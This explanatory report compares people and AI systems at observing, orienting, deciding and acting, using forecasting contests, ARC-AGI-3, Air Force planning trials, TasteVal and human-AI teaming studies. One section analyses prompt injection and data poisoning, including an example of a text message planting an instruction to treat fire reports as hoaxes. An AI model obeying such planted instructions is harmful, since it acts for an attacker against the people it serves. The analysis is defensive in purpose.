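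The models in Kelly and colleagues' test also seldom signaled that an answer might be wrong, expressing doubt or offering an alternative in about 19% of the cases where they failed. Anthropic's models did this much more often than OpenAI's, but the researchers did not check how often either company's models hedged when they were right. Someone reading the output would therefore have little basis for deciding which answers to check.

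### Johnson's case for human orientation

Many military writers accept that machines can help observe but hold that orienting is a human task. Johnson bases the argument on Boyd's account of orientation. People interpret a situation through their experience, culture and emotions, and through rules of thumb learned from earlier cases. When they meet something new, they can look for the explanation that best fits the evidence and notice when their own thinking has gone wrong.

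According to Johnson, machine learning finds patterns in past data, so its predictions get worse when data is scarce, biased or false, as it often is in war. Almost no data exists on nuclear war, so a system meant to predict how a nuclear-armed opponent would behave in a crisis would have to learn from simulations. Opponents also change the rules, which can make old data misleading. Johnson admits that human judgement is "far from perfect" and that intuition produces biases, but argues that people still have a better chance of making sense of an unprecedented situation.

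Johnson's description of how people orient seems right, but it doesn't show that a machine must orient the same way. Boyd listed what goes into a person's picture of the world. A machine with different inputs might form an equally accurate picture, and testing would show whether it does. Johnson also wrote in 2022, mostly about systems trained on fixed data for a narrow task, but current models can search for new information and revise their conclusions as they work.

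### Forecasting as a test

Forecasting tests one part of orientation, since a forecaster must turn scattered news into a judgement about where a situation is heading. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus. Metaculus combined the members' separate forecasts instead of having each team discuss and agree on an answer. On yes-or-no questions, for example, it took the median probability.

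If the answer to a question turns out to be "yes", the bot team's score is 100 × ln(*b* / *p*), where *b* is the probability the bots gave to "yes" and *p* is the probability the professionals gave. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20.03, roughly the score for giving a 41% chance to an event that happened when the professionals gave it 50%. They averaged −1.25 in the spring of 2026 and −0.26 that summer.

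The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better. If the teams were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. This doesn't prove the teams are equally skilled, but the professionals no longer have the statistically significant lead they held in three of the four rounds from mid-2024 to mid-2025.

Wilson found that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and that professionals took six of the top ten places in a combined ranking, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots did not help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, so an organisation that wants machine forecasts as good as the professionals' has to know which bots to use.

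In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on the institute's own test, which compares models with people who have an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) withdrew his earlier judgement that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these agents, but the rankings are public.

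Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by people, disputes how much such tests show. Its *Not So Fast* objects that anyone can settle many ForecastBench questions from a database, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment takes its own topics from people who have decisions to make. The company has an obvious interest in the matter, but its objection is sound within limits. Questions about a rival's intentions may have no data series behind them, and a machine's skill at forecasting temperatures is weak evidence that it can answer them.

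Forecasting is also a limited test of orientation, because somebody has already decided that the question is worth asking, worded it precisely and defined what counts as an answer. A forecasting contest doesn't test whether someone can see that a question is the wrong one, as the dispatcher did with the question about fire engines in the chemical works example.

### Learning an unfamiliar environment

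Johnson's point about novelty needs a different test. ARC-AGI-3 gives players a series of simple turn-based games without explaining the rules or the goal. Players have to find out what each action does, work out how the game works, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. People can solve all the games.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for two set-ups. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The *provider adapter* also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between turns and condenses the history when it gets long. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with the adapter. It also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

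The model worked out each game's mechanics as a set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the position. This looks much like Boyd's analysis and synthesis, so it is hard to argue that machines can only apply patterns from situations they have already seen.

The set-ups differ mainly in memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. No leading model had got past the first level of one game in the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its earlier reasoning was preserved and its history was condensed.

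The adapter score seems fairer for a comparison with people, since human players remember why they made their earlier moves. The standard score is still a useful warning, because an organisation that tests a model with its memory intact and then installs it in a system that discards the memory could lose much of the ability it saw in testing. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize figures in which GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 100% with the adapter but 70.3% without it.

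ARC-AGI-3 has limits as a test of Orient. Its single score covers exploring, understanding, setting goals and planning, so it can't show how good a model is at any one of them, and planning belongs mostly to Decide. The games also have fixed rules, and a model can learn them by trial and error because mistakes do no harm, whereas a platoon commander can't safely test each path through a minefield.

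### What the tests leave out

Neither the forecasting contests nor ARC-AGI-3 tests *local knowledge*. Bots and professionals on Metaculus can draw on much the same published information. A dispatcher may know things that nobody has written down, such as that a particular street floods after heavy rain or that one regular caller always exaggerates. A machine may use these facts well if someone supplies them, but that person first has to realise that the facts matter. People from elsewhere lack local knowledge too, so the advantage belongs to the experienced dispatcher, not to people in general.

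*Unstated goals* are another gap. ARC-AGI-3 makes a player infer the goal, but the goal is built into the game and the player can find it by experimenting. A commander or a customer often wants something they have not said and might not be able to say fully. Mowshowitz, who reviews new AI models, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles with "what did the user want me to do". That is one reviewer's assessment, based partly on other users' reactions, but it shows why a model with a near-perfect score on a game may still misread a vague request.

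The tests also have no opponent. Forecasters may come across false news, but nobody in the contest plants evidence to mislead them in particular. ARC-AGI-3's games don't change their rules when the player starts to win. Boyd's model is largely about opponents who do such things, so these results don't address one of Johnson's main concerns.

### Deception of the first two stages

Security researchers Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier apply Boyd's loop to AI agents in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025). They argue that the traditional analysis assumes inputs are trustworthy. An agent that reads web pages, emails and documents can't assume this, because any of them may come from an adversary.

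The weakness they emphasise is *prompt injection*, the programmer Simon Willison's 2022 name for attacks that hide instructions in the material a model reads. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the outside material as one sequence of text. Nothing in that sequence reliably marks which parts the model should obey, so it may follow a sentence on a web page that looks like an instruction.

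Suppose the fire service uses a program to read fires reported by text message, and one message includes an instruction to treat all other reports from that street as hoaxes. A dispatcher would find this bizarre and probably suspicious. A vulnerable program might obey it and show the dispatcher no sign of a fire there. Even if the program's later reasoning were faultless, it would rest on information the attacker had chosen. For this reason, Schneier and Raghavan argue that stopping models from making things up would not solve the problem.

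Attackers can deceive a machine at both of the first two stages. When it observes, they can fool it with a sticker on a road sign, a false sensor signal or a hidden instruction. They can corrupt its orientation much earlier by placing misleading material where developers will collect it for training, and the effect may stay hidden until a certain phrase triggers it months or years later. A planted instruction can also stay in an agent's memory if the agent summarises the conversation that contained it. Wiping the memory would remove the instruction, but also everything else the agent had learned.

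Schneier and Raghavan contrast this with Boyd's pilots, whose instruments measured physical things. An enemy needed special equipment to fool radar with jamming or stealth, whereas anyone can write a false sentence. But this is a difference between kinds of evidence, not between people and machines. A general who reads written reports also relies on sentences that an enemy may have influenced, and armies deceived each other's generals long before computers existed.

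People are easy to mislead in some ways. When Kelly and colleagues asked about an event that never happened, three out of four people answered with the name of a real treaty. The models made similar mistakes in about 8% of their wrong answers, accepting a false premise or solving the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered one. A plausible lie with no hidden instruction may therefore mislead either people or models.

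People's main advantage is that they usually distinguish between a message's content and who has the right to give them orders. They can also use knowledge from outside the message, for example by noticing that a web address looks wrong or by phoning the supposed sender. Schneier and Raghavan say that models lack this local context and treat an address as valid if its form is correct. This is probably too strong a claim about every current model, because a model can know a lot about suspicious addresses. But a model that knows about a trick may not resist it when it arrives in the same text as the model's instructions.

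The machine's weakness is worse at scale. Copies of the same model share the same flaws, so an attack that works on one may work on the others, whereas a lie that deceives one dispatcher may not deceive another with different experience. Speed adds to the danger because a system that reacts in milliseconds leaves no time for anyone to check the input. But an engineer can try thousands of attacks on a copy of a machine before using it, which nobody could do with a person.

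Schneier and Raghavan suspect that prompt injection can't be fixed in the language models of 2025. Attackers can copy the marks developers use to show where outside text begins and ends, and they can claim a higher rank if developers rank some instructions above others. The essay bases this on how the models work and includes no measurements of how often such attacks succeed or how often people fall for comparable ones. A reader commented that hospitals and governments consist of unreliable people and still work fairly well. That is a good point, because a system can be safer than its parts if something independent checks them. But the check needs its own source of information, so a dispatcher who sees the street only through the compromised program can't provide an independent check.

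### Conditions that favour each side

The table treats the person and the machine as working alone. Several rows could change as models improve, particularly the one on images.

| Stage | Condition | Which side it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Many sources at once, or watching day and night | Machine | It can process far more material without rest |
| Observe | Text and symbols that follow clear rules | Machine | Models did best on these tasks and people did poorly |
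| Observe | Unusual images with hidden or overlapping objects | Person, by a shrinking margin | Most of the models' errors in Kelly and colleagues' test were visual, and extra reasoning helped little |
| Observe | Text from sources that an opponent can write to | Person | A planted instruction can take control of a model |
| Orient | A precise question with plenty of public information | Neither clearly | The best bots and the professionals were almost level in Wilson's comparison |
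| Orient | An unfamiliar system with fixed rules that is safe to experiment on | Machine, if it keeps its earlier reasoning | GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median person |
| Orient | Important local facts that nobody has recorded | Person with experience of the place | The machine has no access to them |
| Orient | Goals that nobody has fully stated | Person who knows those involved | A model may solve the wrong problem well |
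| Orient | A plausible lie with no hidden instruction | Neither clearly | People and models both accept false premises |

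## Are people or machines better at deciding and acting?

Deciding involves *generating* options, *checking* whether each would work, and *choosing* among the workable ones according to what matters most. In the dispatch room, a program might list twelve ways to respond to a fire. Checking would rule out any that rely on an engine already busy elsewhere, and choosing would mean settling how much of the city to leave without cover in the meantime.

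Machines are now much faster than people at generating options. The evidence on checking those options is less clear, and there is very little evidence on choices that depend on values. Machines have long carried out many actions faster and more precisely than people, so the more useful question is when to let them act without human approval.

### The US Air Force's planning trials

Much of the recent evidence on generating options comes from a series of US Air Force trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Each two-week trial covers one or more steps in battle management, the work of directing aircraft and other forces during a fight. Software developers build or adapt tools on site, and military staff try them in a simulated battle.

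In DASH 1, in April 2025, American and Canadian battle managers had to work out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable towards something on the battlefield, such as attacking a target or resupplying a friendly unit. They worked through one scenario without AI, then a similar one with AI tools built by four companies and a team of military programmers. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that the average decision time fell sevenfold with the tools. The tools also responded to more than twice as many problems as the staff had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error".

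In DASH 2, held that July, six companies and one military team watched battle managers match weapons to targets by hand, then built tools to help with the task. Assessors compared the speed, number and quality of options with and without the tools. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the group that runs the trials, said that staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the difference at 400-fold in plans per minute, though some of the tools' plans would not have worked.

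In DASH 3, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British staff and seven development teams had to produce complete *courses of action*, plans that state which resources do what, when and in what order. A plan for a bomber, for example, might need to include refuelling, surveillance and a cyber attack on air defences. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the development teams' tools took less than a minute, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable" and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans passed.

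In May 2026, MASH combined the tools for all three tasks: one proposed actions against a target, another ranked the means of carrying them out, and a third added the supporting forces. Six companies and a military team supplied the software, and Air Force and Space Force staff used it and judged its plans. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes Captain Adam Sochia on the time saved. A week earlier, his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, but with the tool they could do five or six in that time.

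In the July 2026 trial, a member of the Space Force led a mixed crew through scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed partway. The organisers also set problems with no perfect answer, where the staff had to weigh one loss against another. Software measured each run with and without the tools and immediately showed the results to staff and developers. Unfortunately, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives none of those measurements, though this is the only trial in the series that seems to have put much emphasis on choosing.

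### How strong is this evidence?

The speed advantage is hard to dispute. Even if the DASH 2 figures overstate it tenfold, the tools were still 40 times as fast as the staff. The figures on quality are much weaker because nearly all of them come from official announcements and officers' remarks, which leave out how many people took part, how assessors judged whether a plan was valid, and how the weaker tools performed. The Air Force Research Laboratory's human performance unit collected data on workload and teamwork in DASH 2, but the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* gives only the conclusion that AI can speed up decisions while keeping people central.

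Accounts of DASH 2 also differ on accuracy. The official one describes the software as "on par with human performance", but Claude told reporters a few days later that its plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the example of a tool that might pick a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Both statements can be true if the staff made just as many mistakes, but the Air Force published no accuracy figure for the staff. It did give an encouraging estimate that, in one case, changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

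DASH 3 has the most impressive figures, but its comparison is the least even. It compares the best of several tools with typical human performance, so part of the gap between 97% and 48% comes from selecting the top performer only among the tools. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best staff team, or the average tool with the average team, but the Air Force published neither comparison.

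The test conditions were also unusually hard for the people. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the group behind the trials, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the organisers deliberately put the staff under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems to solve in an hour. Most of them knew air operations but also had to plan for space, cyber and naval forces. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of background documents, and people forgot or misremembered some of the details. The company behind the best tool had put all the data into a consistent format and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use, so the 97% also depended on human work done in advance.

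The result still has some value, because real staff do face unfamiliar problems under stress, and a tool that stores every missile's range would help them. But the 48% is a poor estimate of how well experienced planners do their normal work. DASH 3 also does not show that developers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described, because the simulation did not fully include weather. Organisers manually announced weather effects, such as the closure of an airfield.

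The result from MASH is one captain's impression. Sochia's team had also practiced for another week by then, which would have made them somewhat faster without any tool. DASH 1 has a similar weakness, since staff always did the unaided scenario before the aided one. Practice may explain some of a sevenfold or fivefold gain, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

### More plans than anyone can check

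Two of the companies in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each would need five hours to review the solutions to a single problem.

How much so many options help depends on how well the officer can check them. Suppose that 70% of a tool's plans are valid and that its mistakes are independent. A set of ten plans then has a more than 99.99% chance (1 − 0.3¹⁰) of containing at least one valid plan. But an officer who can't tell which plans are valid and picks one at random still has a 30% chance of picking an invalid one. In practice, the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If the software doesn't account for cloud, it will probably make that mistake in every plan that uses an infrared weapon, and generating another hundred plans won't help.

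Machines should be good at checks somebody has already specified, such as whether an aircraft has enough fuel or two plans need the same tanker. As Ohlund put it, "The computer does not forget." A person is more likely to notice that the list of checks is incomplete, but only if they know the subject. Claude described the errors in DASH 2 as subtle, so an officer without experience of infrared weapons might well have missed them. People who produce valid plans only 48% of the time under pressure may also be unreliable at checking plans under the same pressure.

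Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, called some of the tools' plans "about 80% solutions" that gave the staff a starting point. That suggests it is sensible for the machine to draft and the person to correct. It also shows that a plan a tool produces in under a minute may still need work. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

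### Choosing an experiment without running it

The DASH trials test whole planning tools, so it is hard to tell how much of a result comes from good choices. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated choosing experiments from running them. It gave AI models eight research problems, such as selecting training data for a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested, called the Researcher, could only describe an experiment in words. A second AI agent, the Coder, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the results. The Researcher then decided what to try next, until it had used 40 hours on a single AI chip or 120 hours had passed.

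Every Researcher had the same Coder, including the 24 human experts whom Jaffe and Sherburn recruited for comparison. A better result therefore had to come mainly from better experiments or conclusions, not better programming. At least two experts attempted each problem, and only the best human attempt counted.

Jaffe and Sherburn measure skill by how much computing a Researcher needs. They take the final score of whichever run did worse and ask how long each side took to reach it:

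*compute multiplier = expert's chip hours to reach the score ÷ model's chip hours to reach the score*

If the expert took the full 40 hours to reach their final score and a model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2. The multiplier is averaged over six runs per problem and then over the problems. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It was therefore ahead of the best human attempts, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

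This test is fairer than DASH 3 and in one respect harder for the machine, because it compares a model's average run with the best person's attempt. Splitting the work between Researcher and Coder doesn't seem to have distorted the results. When Jaffe and Sherburn let an earlier model, Opus 4.8, do both jobs, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the Coder.

The experts were better than the models at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, the model the researchers describe in most detail on this point, rarely repeated an experiment to see whether the result held up. Most of the better solutions from both the models and the experts combined or adapted published methods, so the fact that the models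 didn't invent anything new is not evidence of a human advantage.

A different test suggests that generating experiments and judging them are separate skills. In *rTaste* (2026), agents read a recent paper, proposed five small experiments, predicted whether each would succeed and ranked them. *rTaste* then ran all five and found that the agents were weaker at judging their own proposals. An agent that can't tell which of its ideas is best will waste much of a limited budget, even if the ideas are good.

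TasteVal tests choices made toward a goal that someone else set. The researchers picked the problems and defined the score, so the results don't show whether a model can decide which problems are worth solving.

### Prediction and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, explain why that limit matters. A Georgia Tech account of their work lists four components of a decision: data about the situation, *prediction* (interpreting the data), *judgement* (determining the best action given goals and values), and the action itself. Data and action correspond roughly to Observe and Act. Prediction covers part of Orient and checking the options, and judgement is choosing among them.

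Decision theorists separate the same two things when they calculate the value of an option:

*value of an option = sum over its possible outcomes of (probability of the outcome × how much the outcome matters)*

A decision requires a prediction of how likely each outcome is and a judgement of how much each one matters. Suppose a dispatcher is deciding whether to send a second engine to a fire. Sending it raises the chance of saving someone trapped inside by 10 percentage points, but creates a 4% chance that somebody in the next district will die because no engine is nearby. If the two deaths count equally, the dispatcher should send the engine. If the fire service considers the death in the next district more than two and a half times as bad, the engine should stay. A program could estimate both percentages and do the calculation, but more accurate percentages would not settle how to weigh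 the two deaths.

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that machine learning has made prediction cheaper, which makes good data and clear judgement more valuable. Both are often missing in war, where data may be poor and people may disagree about their goals. They conclude that armies that rely more on AI will also depend more on people.

The distinction between prediction and judgement is useful but not fixed. A program could learn from a fire chief's past decisions how the chief weighs one death against another, and then predict the chief's judgement. This might work well for routine calls if the chief is consistent and has left a long record. It would work less well in a situation unlike any in the record. The same is true when the chief and the mayor want different things, because there would be no single set of values to learn.

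### Why does the final choice stay with people?

The two common explanations are that machines are bad at choosing by values and that somebody has to answer for the choice. Better machines would remove the first reason but not the second.

After DASH 2, Claude wanted a person to make sure that the plans were viable, and he also thought there would always have to be "a human to decide this is the right thing to do". The need to check viability may shrink as the tools improve. Judging by the DASH 3 figures, a commander interested only in validity would do better to have the best tool check the staff's plans than to have the staff check the tool's. But a workable plan may still be wrong, so checking its validity doesn't settle whether an attack is right.

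There is little evidence that machines choose badly. The closest test is a variation on TasteVal in which Jaffe and Sherburn gave models a vaguer task description and hid how they would score the results. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, so the model did worse when the goal was not fully stated. But the variation covered only four problems, the fall was not statistically significant, and no human expert tried the vaguer version. It also tested whether a model could guess someone else's standard, which is only part of choosing by values.

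Value judgments are hard to test because there is no answer key. Assessors can calculate whether a bomber has enough fuel, but not whether destroying a bridge is worth the risk to people living nearby. They could compare a model's choices with a general's, but where the two differed, they would still have to decide who was right.

Accountability is a better supported explanation for why people keep the choice. Ohlund pointed out after MASH that an air battle manager has no authority to order an attack in space or cyberspace, so the manager prepares options and a general with the right authority chooses. This rule restricts a competent human officer much as it restricts the software, so it can't rest on a belief that machines choose badly. In Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, Colonel Jonathan Zall similarly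 described the aim of DASH 1 as freeing people for decisions "that require moral judgement", though this was a statement of policy that the trial didn't test.

AI companies are a less clear example. *rTaste* cites an assessment in which the evaluator METR found no evidence that any of four leading AI labs relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. Agents write much of the code at such companies, so the labs are willing to delegate a good deal of work. They may leave these decisions to people because agents make them badly, because managers answer to investors and boards for spending, or both.

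Accountability therefore seems the stronger reason, at least in the armed forces, and it will still apply when a tool scores 100% for validity. But it is a reason to keep a person in charge of the values in a decision, not to have them write every option or check every fuel calculation by hand.

### A machine that acts without asking

Sometimes a person can't keep the final choice because there is no time to ask or the person can't answer. A fighter pilot can lose consciousness in a hard turn, or become disoriented and fly a working aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes, which aviators call *controlled flight into terrain*.

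The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, takes over the aircraft when this is about to happen. The US Air Force has used it on F-16s since 2014 and on F-35s since 2019. It works in four steps:

1. It finds the aircraft's position by GPS and compares its projected path with a digital map of the terrain.
2. It calculates, from the aircraft's speed and performance, whether a recovery begun at the last moment would still clear the ground.
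3. When that moment arrives, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.
4. Once the aircraft is safe, it gives control back to the pilot.

The system therefore completes a small OODA loop, from observing to acting, without the pilot having to trigger it. An unconscious pilot is out of this loop, but one who is awake is on it and can override the system during the manoeuvre or switch it off beforehand. Two arrows on the display move towards each other as the danger grows, so the pilot can see that the system is about to act.

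In December 2026 Tal Galaor, head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch, said that Auto-GCAS had saved at least 13 airmen and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) gives these figures in a report that Israel will fit the system to its own F-16s. Lockheed Martin sells the system, but the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* gives a consistent earlier total of 11 pilots and 10 aircraft. In one case, a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training flight, and the system rolled the aircraft upright.

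A count of saves leaves out any crashes that the system failed to prevent. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* reports no controlled flight into terrain with the F-16 version since the system was introduced. This is stronger evidence than the saves alone, though it can only apply to aircraft that have the system.

### Why pilots accepted it

Earlier, less automated systems warned the pilot and left the recovery to them. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes why this wasn't enough. Frequent false alarms made pilots trust the warnings less. Pilots could also misread a warning or carry out the wrong recovery, and an unconscious pilot couldn't respond. For this task, keeping the pilot in the loop meant that the system failed when the pilot most needed it.

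The designers of Auto-GCAS then settled the question of values in advance by ranking three rules: do no harm, don't get in the pilot's way, and avoid the ground. Avoiding the ground comes last because a system that kept interrupting pilots could distract or disorient them, and they might switch it off. The system acts only when it is clear both that the danger is real and that acting would help. In effect, the designers accepted that it would fail to save some pilots so that pilots would leave it on.

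Engineers ran flight tests to find out what pilots would regard as interference. Pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The results gave the engineers a *nuisance budget*, the time between the point when pilots would no longer consider an automatic recovery a nuisance and the last point when the aircraft could still clear the ground. The system acts within that period. A pilot who is awake and aware of the ground would normally have pulled up already, so the system takes very little control away from them.

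Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about why they trusted the system. The most important reason was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots had also seen it work reliably in tests, they could anticipate it from the arrows on the display, and it used the manoeuvre that pilots learn in training. These pilots had far more experience with the system than an ordinary squadron pilot would, so others may not trust it as readily. Lyons and colleagues also warn against too much trust, because a pilot who expects the system to step in every time could fly more recklessly, or use the arrows to judge how low they can go in combat.

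Several features of the task made full automation easier to accept. Everyone involved wants the aircraft to avoid hitting the ground. The danger depends on position, speed and terrain, which instruments can measure, and it doesn't come from an opponent who might try to conceal it. The manoeuvre is short, and the pilot can resume the mission afterwards.

Firing a missile at an approaching aircraft may be just as urgent, but it has few of these features. The aircraft might be an airliner, an enemy may be trying to disguise it, people may disagree about whether to fire, and nobody can undo the result. Urgency alone therefore does not justify taking the person out of the loop. The same test can help with less dramatic decisions. A fire service could reasonably let its program alert the nearest crew as soon as a call comes in, since a dispatcher can call the engine back a minute later. It would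 have much less reason to let the program refuse a call as a hoax, because someone could die before anyone noticed the mistake.

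## How well do people and machines perform together, and what happens when the machine is wrong?

A team shows *complementarity* if it does better than both the person alone and the machine alone. Doing better than just one of them is easy. For example, a weak forecaster who copies most of a strong program's forecasts will improve a great deal but still do worse than the program. An experiment can therefore show complementarity only if it measures the person, the machine and the team on the same task. The published results of the Air Force's DASH trials don't include all three measurements for any task, but more than a hundred other experiments have made them.

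### The average result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare measures as different as accuracy and writing quality, they converted each result to a standard scale called Hedges' *g*. Apart from a small correction for sample size, it is:

*g = (team's average score − comparison's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores*

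On the outcomes that the experiments measured, the teams did better on average than the person alone, with a fairly large effect size of 0.64. But they did worse on average than the person or the machine, whichever was better alone, with an effect size of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The loss came from *decision tasks*, where people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). In *creation tasks*, where they produced open-ended work such as text or images, teams showed a gain (*g* = 0.19). That gain could be due to chance, since only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, but the difference between the two task types was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks let the partners split the work, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI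 each made the whole decision, and the person then picked the final answer. If they are right, teams should benefit from a machine more easily when generating options than when choosing among them.

The partners' relative skill mattered even more. Teams did better than either partner alone when the person was the better performer (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

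Most of the AI in these experiments is now very old, and little of it was generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The estimated loss is slightly larger than before, but the two intervals overlap a good deal.

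This is good evidence that the pattern did not depend on one generation of technology, but it has some weaknesses. Only 171 of the 1,955 results include the AI's score alone, so the comparison with the better partner rests on a small and perhaps unusual part of the research. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step. They included only peer-reviewed work, which takes months to appear, so few if any of the experiments can have used the models of late 2026. The results also vary widely. About 94% of the variation in the comparison with the better partner reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular team will perform.

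One of those differences is how the partners share the task. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI did different parts of the work. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned separate parts in advance, too few to show anything. The newer result is more encouraging, but the teams that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks or more skilled people. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory and want controlled experiments to test it. They do not report that teams were again better at outperforming both partners on creation tasks than on decision tasks, so that part of the 2024 result still needs confirmation.

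Which comparison matters depends on whether the organisation is free to let the software decide. If the law or the chain of command requires a general to decide, the useful comparison is between the general with the software's help and the general alone. On average, people decide better with help. Comparing the assisted general with the software alone then shows how much accuracy the organisation gives up by keeping a person in charge.

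### Why overriding a better machine usually hurts

Suppose the dispatch program picks the right engine on 90 of 100 calls, and the dispatcher alone would pick it on 80. The table shows what happens if the dispatcher takes over 20 of the calls.

| Calls the dispatcher takes over | Program's correct choices | Dispatcher's correct choices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 of 100 | none | 90 |
| 20 at random | 72 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 88 |
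| 20 that include 8 of the program's 10 mistakes | 78 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 94 |

When the dispatcher takes over at random, the team's accuracy is an average of the two partners' accuracies, weighted by how many calls each handles:

*team accuracy = (1 − q) × machine's accuracy + q × person's accuracy*

Here *q* is the share of calls that the dispatcher takes over. If the dispatcher is less accurate than the machine, every increase in *q* lowers the team's accuracy. This holds even when the dispatcher is competent and some of the overrides correct real mistakes.

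In the last row, the dispatcher is no more skilled but chooses better calls to override. The program would have got only 12 of those 20 calls right, and the dispatcher gets 16. Selective overriding therefore helps only if the person is more accurate than the machine on the cases they take over, even if they are less accurate overall. The condition is stricter when there are only two options, because overriding then means reversing the machine's answer. More than half of the overrides must correct a mistake, although a machine that is right 90% of the time is wrong in only one case in ten.

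A person can meet this condition only with some clue about when the machine is wrong, such as the experienced dispatcher's knowledge that a street floods after heavy rain, rather than a vague feeling that the program has been right too often. The partners also need to make different mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found that people and models struggle with different kinds of question, which suggests that they often do.

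Two results that Vaccaro and colleagues cite from one earlier paper fit this arithmetic well. Several tasks in that paper used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same 73% accuracy. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the team 69%. That is the accuracy expected if people had judged a random 22% or so of the reviews themselves and accepted the AI's answers on the rest. In identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time and the team 90%. Choosing at random between the AI's answers and their own could not have raised accuracy to 90%, so people must have had some ability to tell which of the AI's answers to accept.

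Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust a machine with it. This is plausible but untested, and the bird and hotel-review tasks differ in other ways that might explain the results. If the suggestion is right, having people approve or reject a machine's answers will become less useful as machines improve, because fewer people will be good enough at the task to spot the mistakes.

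### Wrong advice does more harm than wrong data

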